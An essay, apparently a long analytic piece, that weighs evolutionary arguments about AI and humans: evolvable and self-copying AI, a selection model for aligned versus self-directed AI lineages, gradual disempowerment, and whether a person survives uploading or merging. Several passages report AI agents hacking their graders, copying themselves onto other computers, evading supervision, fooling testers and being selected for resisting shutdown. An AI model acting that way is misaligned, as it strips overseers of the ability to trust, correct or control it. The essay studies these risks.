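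The proposed early signs of a joint human-AI organism are weaker evidence than they may seem. When people began to keep cattle, adults who could digest milk did better in some regions, and the genes for digesting it spread. Cattle changed human evolution, but nobody thinks a herder and a cow are one organism. AI that affects who marries whom could likewise change human evolution without forming a single organism with humans.

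Rainey draws a similar distinction in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), which describes three routes by which AI might join with humans.

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the human-AI pair reproduce? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems that people live with | No, developers update it | No | Selection on humans changes, but there is no joint individual |
| AI lineages that copy themselves and form partnerships with people | Yes | It could, if their interests became aligned | A joint individual is possible, with conflict along the way |
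| AI that children inherit from their parents | Only as part of the pair | Yes | The clearest candidate for a joint individual |

Today's large language models broadly belong in the top row. Retraining keeps what worked, so they accumulate improvements, but they have what Rainey calls "persistence without descent". They could come close to a transition if institutions allowed people to reproduce only in connection with a particular AI system, but Rainey thinks they would still mostly fall short unless the human-AI pair itself had offspring. The global brains that Heylighen and Schneider describe are of this kind.

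"Autogenic" means that the new partner comes from within a lineage, as AI comes from humans, rather than from outside. As a warning, Rainey cites a cancer that began in one Tasmanian devil. Its cells spread to other devils and now evolve as a separate lineage that harms the species it came from. A human creation could likewise develop interests opposed to ours. It could also join with us and take control, as the nucleus did in complex cells. Rainey argues that once selection acts on the pair, it makes no difference which partner created the other, and that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

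He also suggests that businesses may already provide conditions in which a joint individual could develop. Companies compete and differ, but they don't usually have offspring. If a company put its routines, knowledge and training methods into an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site and hire new people, and the new company would resemble the old one. Competition would then favour companies whose copies worked well, and these companies would tend to hire and keep people who followed the AI's instructions.

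This is a more realistic danger than the inherited device, because companies can copy themselves in months and already have an incentive to. But it isn't clearly a union of humans and AI, because a copied company would have to find its own workers instead of inheriting them. Many lichen-forming fungi spread in a similar way, through spores that have to find new algae wherever they land. Evolution would act on the AI and its routines, and people would be more like a resource that the AI used.

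### Evolution without a partnership

Other biologists expect AI to evolve by itself. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn in *Evolvable AI* (2026) that AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Eörs Szathmáry, who helped create the theory of major transitions, says the result could be a new one in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans" (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*).

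If evolvable AI replaced humans, the two would not have merged, but the change could still be a transition in the same sense as language. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith originally defined transitions mainly as changes in how information is stored and passed on. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes that their list of eight included human society with language, and that critics objected because no free-living units had joined into a larger individual. A transition of this kind would therefore not show that people and machines were becoming one organism.

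Müller and colleagues describe two ways for AI to evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and which systems get copied, as farmers do with cattle. In an "ecosystem" scenario, AI systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those that copy themselves best become common. Their examples include Tierra, a computer world built around 1990 in which small programs competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs soon evolved that were too short to copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying instructions. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, and the parasites were far too simple to plan it.

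The paper therefore doesn't tie the danger to human-level intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence. Self-copying AI would also need electricity and computers, and would eventually divert them from people who need them.

Attempts to control it could make things worse. Suppose a clean-up program deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of a rare type that is good at hiding, and the survivors multiply again before the next round. Each round makes the hiders 50 times more common relative to the rest. If they begin as one copy in a million, then after four rounds there are

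50⁴ / 1,000,000 ≈ 6

hiders for every ordinary copy. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in much the same way. Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over AI's reproduction has to be complete.

They don't think breeding is safe either. Developers breed AI for intelligence, which might help it escape, whereas farmers bred cattle for milk and meat, which didn't help cattle escape.

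### Boudry's reply

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who wrote an earlier paper on the subject with Simon Friederich, agrees that AI evolving in the wild would be dangerous but thinks it is much further off. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that today's AI is domesticated because companies, customers and regulators all select for systems that are helpful and obedient, sometimes to the point of flattery. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) presents the argument for general readers.

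They disagree, for example, about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves AI agents for writing software. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model produce a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that it is still selective breeding, because people chose the tests, which largely determine which agents have descendants.

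He is right that people do the selecting, but they have less control over the variation. In the model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), humans control the measure of success, while the AI programs determine what their successors are like. Humans may not keep control of the measure of success either. OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program that graded them, and grading is people's main tool for selecting AIs.

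Müller and colleagues also object that many people can now copy and modify AI, and that some of them select for attention-grabbing or criminal uses. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, only with many breeders. Medieval farmers developed their crops without a central plan, and dogs became more varied because people wanted different things from them. A harmful AI bred by criminals serves the criminals' purposes, not its own. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't make the AI less harmful.

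*Reply to Boudry* (2026), by Müller and colleagues, makes a stronger point about breeding, which is that developers can judge complex AI mainly by how it behaves, so their tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. It is therefore no longer possible to offer the reassurance that AI can't copy itself at all. But for AI to evolve, the copies would also have to differ in ways that they passed on, and keep multiplying outside anyone's control.

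In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have nearly always judged by outward results, since people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. He also denies that AI deceives the way animals do. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring because the eyes fool predators, whereas misleading a user does not lead to more copies of a language model.

That seems mostly right about a single conversation. It is less convincing about testing, because developers keep and release the models that pass. Boudry argues that developers select against deception by retraining models they catch deceiving. But they can't select against deception they don't notice, so the model they release may be one that fooled its testers.

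Rana and Singh (2026) propose in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators measure how close a system is to being able to evolve, instead of debating whether it counts as bred or wild. The two sides disagree less about policy than about forecasts, since Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves.

Boudry also thinks that escaped AI wouldn't mean the end of the world, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and tame AIs could hunt the wild ones. The comparison with parasites holds only if the AI needs humans as a parasite needs its host. An AI that could run power stations and repair its own computers would be more like a competitor, and competitors do cause extinctions. Boudry himself mentions the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction. His hope for tame AIs is more reasonable, though it assumes that they stay tame and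 strong enough to hunt the wild ones.

Neither side gives much reason to expect a merger. Bred AI would resemble maize, which depends on people without being part of them. Wild AI could in principle form partnerships with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their hosts. But biologists know of only a handful of cases in nearly four billion years in which a bacterium became an organelle of another cell, while parasites and competitors are countless. *Pan-Evo* even suggests that the information carried by humans and by AI may be in the early stages of splitting apart, somewhat like one species becoming two.

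### Whether a planet can be a Darwinian individual

Even if families or companies formed joint individuals with AI, the result would be a population of these individuals, not one planet-wide organism. In a blog post on Rainey and Hochberg's article, Bownds (2025) interprets the article as predicting faster competition between different combinations of culture and AI. Selection could act on such combinations if they also left offspring that resembled them, but it can't act on a planetary organism with no rivals.

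A thing might evolve by natural selection without having offspring, if the process modelled in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* counts as natural selection. In the model, the environment produces units that have no parents. The units decay at different rates and change the environment around them, and at regular intervals an extinction removes them all. But the model contains many units of two types and starts them again after each extinction, whereas the Earth has one global civilisation, which might not start again if it were wiped out.

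A planetary organism could arise if one combination of culture and AI defeated all the others. Its earlier competition might have given it good ways of controlling its parts. After its victory, though, it would be like a single well in the bacterial experiment, with no other communities to replace it if its mix went wrong. In the control, where nobody selected for balance, the faster-growing cells took over every time. Companies or AI systems that grew at the expense of the whole could take over in the same way. An animal's body is also a single community of cells, but its defences against cancer come from a long history of selection among bodies, and a planetary organism would have no such history at its own scale.

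Moravec hopes for several Metamen around the solar system or nearby stars, which would eventually solve this problem. If a civilisation founded self-sufficient colonies that resembled it, and some of these founded more colonies than others, whole civilisations could evolve by natural selection. That would take an extremely long time, and it would start only after the first civilisation had survived without such selection.

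Shi lists standards other than evolution that biologists and philosophers have proposed for being an individual, such as maintaining oneself, integrating information and persisting over time. A worldwide network of people and AI might meet some of them without ever having offspring. Stock could then be right that Metaman is in some sense a living being and that it develops by conscious design. But natural selection would give no reason to expect Metaman, because people and their machines would have to design the controls that animals inherited from their ancestors.

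## Whether selection would favour human interests

Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed and repair them. If he was right, natural selection might protect people whether or not they merged with AI. But machines could depend on people without serving their interests, just as people depend on hens for eggs even though many hens live badly.

### Helping people as insurance

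In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to work out when dependence on humans would lead to AI that benefits them.

The model follows competing lineages of AI. A lineage is a set of copies with the same design, such as one company's family of models. A generation is one cycle of training and release, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, some copies use part of their resources to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call these copies aligned. The others are self-directed and use all their resources to make more copies. The labels describe only behaviour, so an aligned copy need not care about anyone.

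A lineage gains no advantage over its rivals merely by making people better off. Healthier and richer people can build more data centres, but every lineage can compete for space in them, including those that did nothing to help. The helpful lineage supplies all the resources for helping and gets only a share of the benefit.

Shared failures can change whether selection favours alignment. Copies in an AI lineage run the same code, often on the same equipment, so a single flaw or cyberattack may disable all of them. If people then restore mainly the copies that helped them, an aligned lineage recovers better after a disaster, even though it grows more slowly in normal times.

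### A toy example

In an invented example, each cycle has a 0.8 probability of being normal, in which case aligned copies multiply by 1.5 and self-directed copies by 2. In the remaining cycles there is a shared failure. People then restore all the aligned copies, so their number stays the same, while the number of self-directed copies falls to a fraction *s* of what it was.

If a fraction *f* of the copies is aligned, the lineage multiplies by 2 − 0.5*f* in a normal cycle and by *f* + *s*(1 − *f*) after a failure. Growth compounds, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of these factors:

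*G*(*f*) = 0.8 ln(2 − 0.5*f*) + 0.2 ln(*f* + *s*(1 − *f*)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best aligned share,

*f* = 0.8 − 0.8*s*/(1 − *s*),

or 0 if this is negative. The table shows how much a lineage grows over five typical cycles, four of them normal and one with a failure.

| *s* | Best aligned share | Growth with no aligned copies | Growth with only aligned copies | Growth at the best share |
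|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | dies out | 5.1-fold | 5.2-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 1.6-fold | 5.1-fold | 5.4-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 4.8-fold | 5.1-fold | 6.1-fold |
| 0.5 | 0 | 8-fold | 5.1-fold | 8-fold |

With *s* = 0.1, self-directed copies multiply by an average of 1.62 per cycle and aligned copies by only 1.4. But a lineage made up entirely of self-directed copies loses nine-tenths of its members in every failure, so over time it does much worse than one in which about 71% of copies are aligned. Once *s* reaches 0.5, the protection that aligned copies provide against failures no longer makes up for their slower growth, and selection favours a lineage with no aligned copies.

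Mixing works only if the copies behave independently. If they all do the same thing in each cycle, the best lineage in this example is fully aligned when *s* is below about 0.32 and fully self-directed when it is above. Copies of one model may well act together. Lo and Zhao report that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in attacking outside systems in 2026.

### The two thresholds

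In the toy example, *s* can rise because people restore self-directed copies by mistake, or because those copies can restore themselves. The full model separates these causes. Let *p* be the chance of a shared failure in a cycle and *c* the fraction of a copy's resources that alignment costs. People restore an aligned copy with probability *q* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *q*, so *q* measures how accurately they target their help. Finally, let *k* be AI's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it. If people do nothing else for AI, and *q* is above one half, the best aligned share is

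*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q* + *k*)/(2*q* − 1),

again with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The term *p*/*c* is the value of the insurance, and the rest is what mistakes and autonomy take away from it.

Suppose that failures happen in 2% of cycles and alignment takes up 10% of resources. If AI can't restore itself at all, the best aligned share is only 20% even when people target their help perfectly, and selection favours some alignment only when their accuracy is above about 85.5%. If AI has a tenth of people's capacity to restore it, they need about 93% accuracy. Once AI has about a fifth of that capacity, no accuracy is high enough.

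The outlook is much better if people also reward aligned copies in normal times, for example by buying more of them. If the reward is a fraction *B* of a copy's normal growth, selection favours full alignment whenever (2*q* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. If accuracy is 90% and full alignment reduces growth by 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. Customers already do something like this when they pay for useful AI, so the thresholds are probably too pessimistic for the present. But customers reward what seems useful to them, and the studies of reliance suggest that they may become worse at judging it.

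AI's dependence on people could also weaken if a lineage put resources into its own backups and repair systems. In the model, once this does more for its recovery than putting the same resources into helping people, the optimal aligned share drops abruptly to zero. Dependence could weaken too if AI became so abundant that people could no longer restore much of it. This second danger depends on the kind of repair, since engineers can replace only so many damaged machines in a week, while one software patch can fix every copy.

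### Who does the checking, and whether it is enough

Someone has to find out which systems deserve restoring, which takes time and money. Suppose a thousand companies use the same AI, and one of them spends $50,000 investigating whether it misleads users. If the AI improves as a result, all thousand benefit but only one has paid, so each company would rather leave the investigation to another.

Lo and Zhao model this free-rider problem as natural selection among people. If everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, people who check grow in number more slowly than people who don't, and eventually disappear. Selection then no longer favours alignment. If the checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, checking can last, but only if enough people do it at the start, because a few checkers can't give alignment an advantage.

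This is probably the least realistic part of the model, because it treats checking as an inherited trait. In practice, governments can tax everyone and hire inspectors, as they do for food and aircraft. But the free-rider problem remains between countries, since each government may hope that another will do the expensive testing.

Even where selection favours some alignment, it may be too little for people to survive. In the model, aligned activity speeds up human population growth and self-directed activity slows it down, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to AI's influence, people eventually need an aligned share above

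harm / (harm + benefit),

where harm and benefit are the effects of equal amounts of self-directed and aligned activity. If the two are equally strong, more than half of AI activity has to be aligned. In the numerical example above, selection favours 20% at most, which is enough only if aligned activity does over four times as much good as self-directed activity does harm.

Below the required share, the outcome depends on how autonomous AI is. If AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population falls towards zero. If AI can't restore itself at all, a shrinking human population can't repair it after later failures, so AI collapses and people recover. Butler was partly right, since in the model AI's complete dependence on people prevents it from wiping them out, though not from doing them great harm.

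Luck can also affect whether alignment reaches the required level. When Lo and Zhao assumed that a larger human population was better at restoring AI, alignment reached that level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point. Early failures could help people by holding back AI while the human population grew. The numbers behind the 52% are illustrative and the real ones are hard to estimate, so it is not a forecast.

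Developers currently decide which AI systems to copy and can align them directly. Penalising misbehaviour helps only up to a point, because harsh penalties from fallible judges can favour systems that only look aligned or that escape supervision. Alignment may also erode once developers no longer have control. Suppose full alignment leaves a lineage with 5% fewer copies per cycle than a self-directed one, and nobody gives aligned systems preferential help. After 50 cycles, or roughly one human generation, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems would fall to about 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077 of its starting value.

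With better targeting, the erosion can be slow enough to mislead people. In another set of simulations, the average aligned share was still at least 87% during the first human generation after control ended, but its long-run level was between 20% and 48%. So good behaviour soon after people loosen control is weak evidence that it will last.

### What competition might remove

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two futures in which competition produces ever more capable forms of life but removes what makes life worthwhile. In one, uploaded minds outsource their arithmetic to specialised modules, then their talking, and finally their decisions about their own lives. Minds that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out to those that outsource. The result may be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody conscious in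 it. In the other future, the workers are conscious but do nothing except dull work, because humour, friendship and play no longer help anyone to reproduce.

Past evolution gives only limited reason to expect that selection would favour human interests. Play and friendship may have helped our ancestors to reproduce, but that doesn't mean they would help uploaded minds to do so. People today have far fewer children than they could, which has let incomes rise faster than population, but minds that could copy themselves in moments might multiply until each earned barely enough to keep running. The long rise of intelligence on Earth also doesn't show that evolution usually goes well, because planets where it went badly would have no observers.

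Bostrom adds that people could lose without dying out. Suppose people who make time for leisure increase their wealth by 4% a year, while agents who only work increase theirs by 5%. If the agents start with 1% of all wealth, they own about 55% after 500 years. The people are much richer than before, but they control a shrinking share of the world.

Copied minds might form superorganisms of their own. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines an employer who saves an uploaded worker's state when she is most alert, starts a fresh copy from it for each short job, and deletes the copy afterwards. This might increase output severalfold, but only if the copies accept deletion. A copy that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, but one that cared about the group, or regarded the other copies as itself, would not. In a market where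 wages barely cover the cost of running a mind, even a modest advantage would let copies willing to be deleted outbid the others for computers.

Such a group would fit the biological meaning of "superorganism" better than a union of humans and AI, because its members would descend from one mind, as the cells of a body descend from one cell. Unmerged people would not be members. Shulman's talk from the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), applies the argument to intelligent programs in general. That version is closer to current practice, because developers already run large teams of AI agents. Lo and Zhao cite about 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026.

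In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects competition to spread harmful traits among AI systems even if some developers are careful. He calls a system selfish if it spreads at the expense of others, whatever it intends. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when that looks profitable and safe. If it earns more, other companies will copy it. Over time, selection may also favour AIs that are hard to remove, because companies can easily discard those that are simple to switch off.

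Hendrycks also does not expect AI systems to value people's judgement for long. Once AI is better at all kinds of thinking, he expects a group of humans and AI systems to be like a jury of toddlers and adults.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the future even if every AI system did what its owner asked. On this account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions have always needed people. Companies need workers, whose wages then make them customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, which limits how destructive it can be. If AI could fill all these roles, institutions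 would have much less reason to look after people.

Oil states offer some evidence, because a government that gets most of its money from oil depends less on its citizens' taxes and often answers to them less. But Norway was a democracy before it found a great deal of oil, and it still is one. This suggests that good institutions can outlast the needs that helped to create them, if people build them early enough.

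Institutions might fail to keep each other in check. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for money, but the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. Owning shares might not protect people for long either. English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The more profit restrictions on AI prevent, the more companies gain by evading them, so Kulveit and colleagues regard restrictions mostly as stopgaps.

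If they are right, no single reform would be enough. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, calls for "a whole-of-society approach" in Landymore's *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (2026).

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. But AI depends on power lines, chip factories and public order, and people losing their livelihoods could strike or elect a government that halted development. They would be less likely to do so if they were getting richer, and Kulveit and colleagues think general prosperity could hide the loss of control until it was hard to reverse.

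### Breeding, law and cooperation

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that AI is domesticated because people choose which systems to copy. Boudry accepts in *Quillette* that natural selection can produce selfish creatures in computers as well as in nature, so the dispute is about who does the selecting.

In the toy example, if buyers reward aligned copies enough to raise their normal growth from 1.5 to 2, those copies grow as fast as self-directed ones, and a fully aligned lineage wins for any *s* below 1. A tax that lowered the growth of self-directed copies from 2 to 1.5 would have the same effect.

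But the buyers' interests can conflict with other people's. A landlord may choose an AI because it is good at raising rents, at the tenants' expense. People's control over copying protects well against AI that pursues its own ends, but much less well against gradual disempowerment, in which AI does what companies and governments want.

Laws can protect people whom the buyers ignore, just as they stop drug companies from profiting by skipping safety trials. In early Victorian Britain, bakers commonly whitened bread with alum, but the practice became riskier and rarer after Parliament introduced inspections and prosecutions. Bostrom argues more generally that society helps determine which types are fit. He would rather tax the outsourcing of mental work than ban it, and would subsidise minds that can enjoy their lives.

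He doubts that one country could do this for long, because countries that cared only about output would outgrow it. He thinks only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could steer evolution in the long run. It might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code strong enough to enforce itself. His argument seems too pessimistic for human societies, since many countries with strict labour laws are among the richest. It is more plausible for minds that can copy themselves in seconds, because small differences in growth would compound very quickly.

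Cooperation also evolves. Soybean plants feed bacteria in their roots in exchange for nitrogen. When the bacteria in one part of a root supply too little, the plant reduces their oxygen, and they multiply less. Lo and Zhao's model requires this kind of targeting, which evolved in soybeans. But it works because the plant controls something the bacteria need. If AI no longer needs anything from people, it may cooperate only with other AI. Hendrycks thinks the mechanisms that make animals cooperate are unlikely to protect humans and may even backfire.

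The copies in Shulman's superorganisms would cooperate extremely well. Two countries that distrusted each other could form joint inspection teams from copies that each side had tested. Regularly resetting the copies to a saved state would keep their values from drifting and limit what they could reveal. This might make a treaty to restrain competition much easier to enforce. But the same copies could staff a police force that never disobeyed, so the benefit depends heavily on who controls them.

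### Letting evolution run

Those who want intelligence to evolve freely often argue that competition will defeat any attempt at human control, but competition also threatens their own hopes. Goertzel wants a future of happiness, growth and choice, and selection would preserve happiness and choice only if they helped minds to spread. People who merged with AI would face the same pressure, because a human-AI pair that gave up the human's friendships and hobbies might grow faster than a pair that kept them.

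Unchecked evolution might not even be good for AI. Hendrycks expects arms races that waste resources and leave AI systems in constant conflict, with selfish systems exploiting generous ones. Shulman describes space colonists who use nearly everything they find to reach the next place sooner, because slower colonists arrive too late. Fitness is also a poor measure of worth. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills all mammals and is therefore fitter than they are.

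Anyone who expects competition to overwhelm human plans therefore needs a reason to think their own plans will survive. A planetary superorganism might provide one if it restrained competition among its parts, which would make it a singleton in Bostrom's sense. It could protect happiness or freedom even when these reduced output. But people would have to design those protections, which is also a form of human control.

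### What to measure

Some of this disagreement is about facts that researchers could collect. The table lists results that would point in opposite directions.

| What to measure | Selection favours people if | Selection works against people if |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of AI systems after serious failures | People do almost all the restoring | Systems increasingly restore themselves |
| Decisions to keep or replace AI systems | People keep well-behaved systems much more often | Behaviour makes little difference |
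| Versions that gain the most users | Their users are better off months later | Their users are worse off but find them hard to give up |
| Business decisions made mainly by AI | People can reverse them, and the reversals last | Reversals are rare or have little effect |
| Government policy as AI profits replace taxes on wages | Policy still follows what citizens want | Citizens' wishes matter less and less |

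Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the amount AI spends without supervision, the complexity of laws, and how much popular culture people still create. These figures would be useful but hard to interpret. If AI makes more decisions, people may be losing control, or they may be delegating work they don't want to do. Asking managers to overrule a random sample of AI decisions, and recording what changes, would help show which is happening.

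Researchers could already test how accurately people target their support by planting known faults in some AI systems and counting how often buyers and inspectors reject those systems. With the earlier figures of 2% for failures and 10% for the cost of alignment, and no rewards in normal times, 80% accuracy would be too low for selection to favour any alignment. 95% accuracy would be enough only while AI's capacity to restore itself stayed below about 13% of people's.

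## Whether a person and their values would survive joining a larger mind

Competition could eliminate friendship, play and anything else that no longer gives merged minds an advantage. Even without competition, people who join a larger mind might cease to exist, stop caring about what they used to care about, or keep caring but lose the power to act on it.

A person's identity, values and power to act don't always survive together. Someone who converts to a new religion is the same person with different values. A loyal pupil may carry on a dead teacher's values without being the teacher. A prisoner usually keeps both identity and values but can do little with them. A promise that people will "still be themselves" after merging with AI is therefore unclear about which of these would survive.

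### What makes someone the same person

People sometimes say that a friend is "no longer the same person" since an accident. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) explains that this mixes two kinds of sameness. If he paints a white billiard ball red, it is no longer just like it was, but it is still the same ball. Philosophers call this second kind of sameness numerical identity, and people are worrying about it when they ask whether they will survive. Parfit thought he might be a different sort of person after marrying, but he would still be alive.

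The two main accounts of what preserves numerical identity lead to different advice about merging. On psychological accounts, a future person is you if they inherit your memories, beliefs and character in the right way. Most philosophers writing on this since the early twentieth century have held some version of that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*. On bodily accounts, a future person is you if they have your living body, or at least enough of your brain.

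| Change | Bodily account | Psychological account |
|---|---|---|
| An implant added to an intact brain | You survive | You survive if memory and character mostly carry on |
| Electronic parts gradually replace the whole brain and work just as it did | You die at some point | You survive, if the result is conscious |
| A scan destroys the brain and a computer runs a copy | You die | You survive, if the copy is conscious |
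| A scan leaves the brain unharmed and a computer runs a copy | You stay in your body, and the copy is someone else | Unclear, because two people have inherited your mind |
| The brain stays, but new memories and a new character replace the old | You survive | You die |

The possibility of copying a mind is awkward for people who hope to survive by uploading. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, the dying Jake Sullivan pays a company to move his mind into an android. He comes out of the scanner still in his old body and still dying, while a healthy android believes it is Jake. In a *Nautilus* extract from her 2019 book *Artificial You*, Susan Schneider uses the story to argue against the idea, accepted by many transhumanists, that a person is a pattern of information. Both Jakes have the pattern, and they can't both be him. Someone could add that the real Jake must also follow an unbroken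 path through space. The man in the old body would then be Jake, but nobody could survive by uploading.

Philosophers are far from agreeing on what it takes for a person to survive. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34% leaned towards a psychological account of personal identity and 17% towards a biological one. Asked about a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, 38% called this survival and 31% called it death. In a 2020 repeat of the survey, about twice as many respondents considered uploading death as considered it survival.

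### Schneider's warning

In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. The customer wants to be more intelligent and live longer. But if the process removes something the customer needs to exist, someone else will enjoy those benefits, and buying the package amounts to suicide. Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility", meaning that nobody should be confident of surviving the change while accounts of identity remain so disputed. They would also require sellers to tell customers about the dispute, much as American hospitals often require counselling before a genetic test.

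Warning customers that they might die would be easy and seems reasonable. It would help less than a medical warning because doctors can count how many patients a drug has killed. Everyone who comes out of Merge will remember going in and say that it worked, so we can't tell from their reports whether the original customer died.

Schneider hopes that consciousness, at least, will be easier to test. Surgeons could replace a small part of the brain with a chip and ask the patient whether any experience had gone missing. But if the chip sends exactly the same signals as the tissue it replaced, the patient will give the same answers as before, even if some experience has gone.

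### Parfit's doubt that identity matters

In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit imagines operations that replace different shares of someone's cells with exact duplicates. A patient with 1% replaced is clearly still the same person, while the result of replacing 100% seems to be a mere replica. Most people assume that every case in between must be one or the other. If so, there must be a critical percentage, perhaps 49%, at which replacing a few more cells would determine whether the patient survived. Nobody could find it, because every patient would wake up sure of having survived.

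Parfit concludes that no exact percentage of change marks the point where someone stops being the same person. He compares cases of partial change to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later under the same name and rules. Someone who knows these facts and still asks whether it is the same club is asking about a choice of words. In his view, the psychological links between earlier and later people are what matters in survival, and identity is only a label for the usual case in which those links hold.

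Course notes from Pomona College (2023) raise a natural objection to the idea that survival can be indeterminate. Suppose someone will wake up in a white room. If it is indeterminate whether that person is me, then it is also indeterminate whether I will see the room, which seems impossible. Comparing a person to a club may hide what people are afraid of, because a club doesn't see anything. But it seems there could be a definite answer in every case only if people had something indivisible, such as a soul, and there is little evidence that they do.

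If Parfit is right, Schneider's question of whether the customer survives Merge may have no answer. That offers the customer only limited comfort, because they can still lose their memories, intentions and character.

### One per cent a month

Chalmers asks what would happen if surgeons replaced 1% of the brain of a man named Dave every month with a silicon circuit that did exactly the same job. After one month he is surely still Dave. If replacing 1% never turns him into someone else, he is still Dave after 100 months, when none of the original brain is left. Anyone who denies this has to believe that one of the replacements killed him. The surgeons could also replace one neuron at a time, and it is hard to believe that losing a single neuron could kill anyone.

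An argument of the same form leads to the false conclusion that a single grain of sand is a heap. If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then removing all but the last grain also leaves a heap. Many small steps can add up to a large change even though no single step makes the difference. Dave might likewise survive each operation almost completely but hardly survive all of them together. Chalmers considers this reply but doubts it, partly because the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, and few people think this gradually kills them. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but would hesitate to undergo a scan that destroyed his brain.

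The example is persuasive largely because Dave's mind changes so little. Each circuit copies the old tissue perfectly, so he has the same memories, tastes and jokes at the end. On a psychological account, none of the 100 steps loses anything, so nothing is lost overall. But people who want to merge with AI want to become different. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of their mind if each stage were reasonably continuous with the one before. This seems less certain than Dave's survival, because the small changes in a redesign add up.

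Parfit's 1971 article "Personal Identity" distinguishes psychological *continuity* from *connectedness*. Continuity requires only a chain in which each stage has strong psychological links to the next, while connectedness requires direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Suppose each version of a person remembers living through the last twenty upgrades but nothing earlier. An unbroken chain joins version 100 to version 1, but version 100 remembers nothing of version 1's life. Parfit suggested that connectedness matters more. If so, making the changes slowly might make them easier to accept without reducing the final loss.

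Some advocates of merging expect a loss on this scale. Goertzel wrote in *A Cosmist Manifesto* that even if something that developed continuously from him exists in the far future, it may not identify itself as the same self as the Ben Goertzel of about 2010. Turchin and Joslyn went further, writing in their manifesto on Principia Cybernetica Web that immortal persons may come to differ from us as much as we differ from viruses. They thought the "defining principle" of a person would probably stay the same, as it had for genes. This is a strange kind of immortality, since few people would feel they had survived merely because something distantly descended from them had.

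### Linking two brains

Unlike uploading and upgrading, which change one mind, creating a planetary mind would require combining many. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe in unusual detail how two people might become one. The two halves of a brain are joined by the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. Surgeons have sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy, and in tests each half of the brain then seems to have its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola propose the reverse, which is to build a similar connection between two people's brains.

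Their explanation depends on how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, directs attention. Each area receives its own signals and can often interpret them in several ways. Signals from other areas influence which interpretation it settles on, so the whole cortex tends to focus on the same object. If enough connections joined two brains, each could influence the other in the same way. Both would come to represent the same things, forming a single stream of conscious thought with access to both people's knowledge. This would take time, because each brain would have to learn what the other's signals meant. Sotala and Valpola estimate that a brain would need months or years to integrate with an artificial extension, which they call an exocortex. They think people linked through such devices could perhaps keep several streams of thought going at once.

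They think a merger would probably need at least millions of connections. The first Neuralink implant had 1,024 electrodes, and the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, has about 200,000 times as many fibres.

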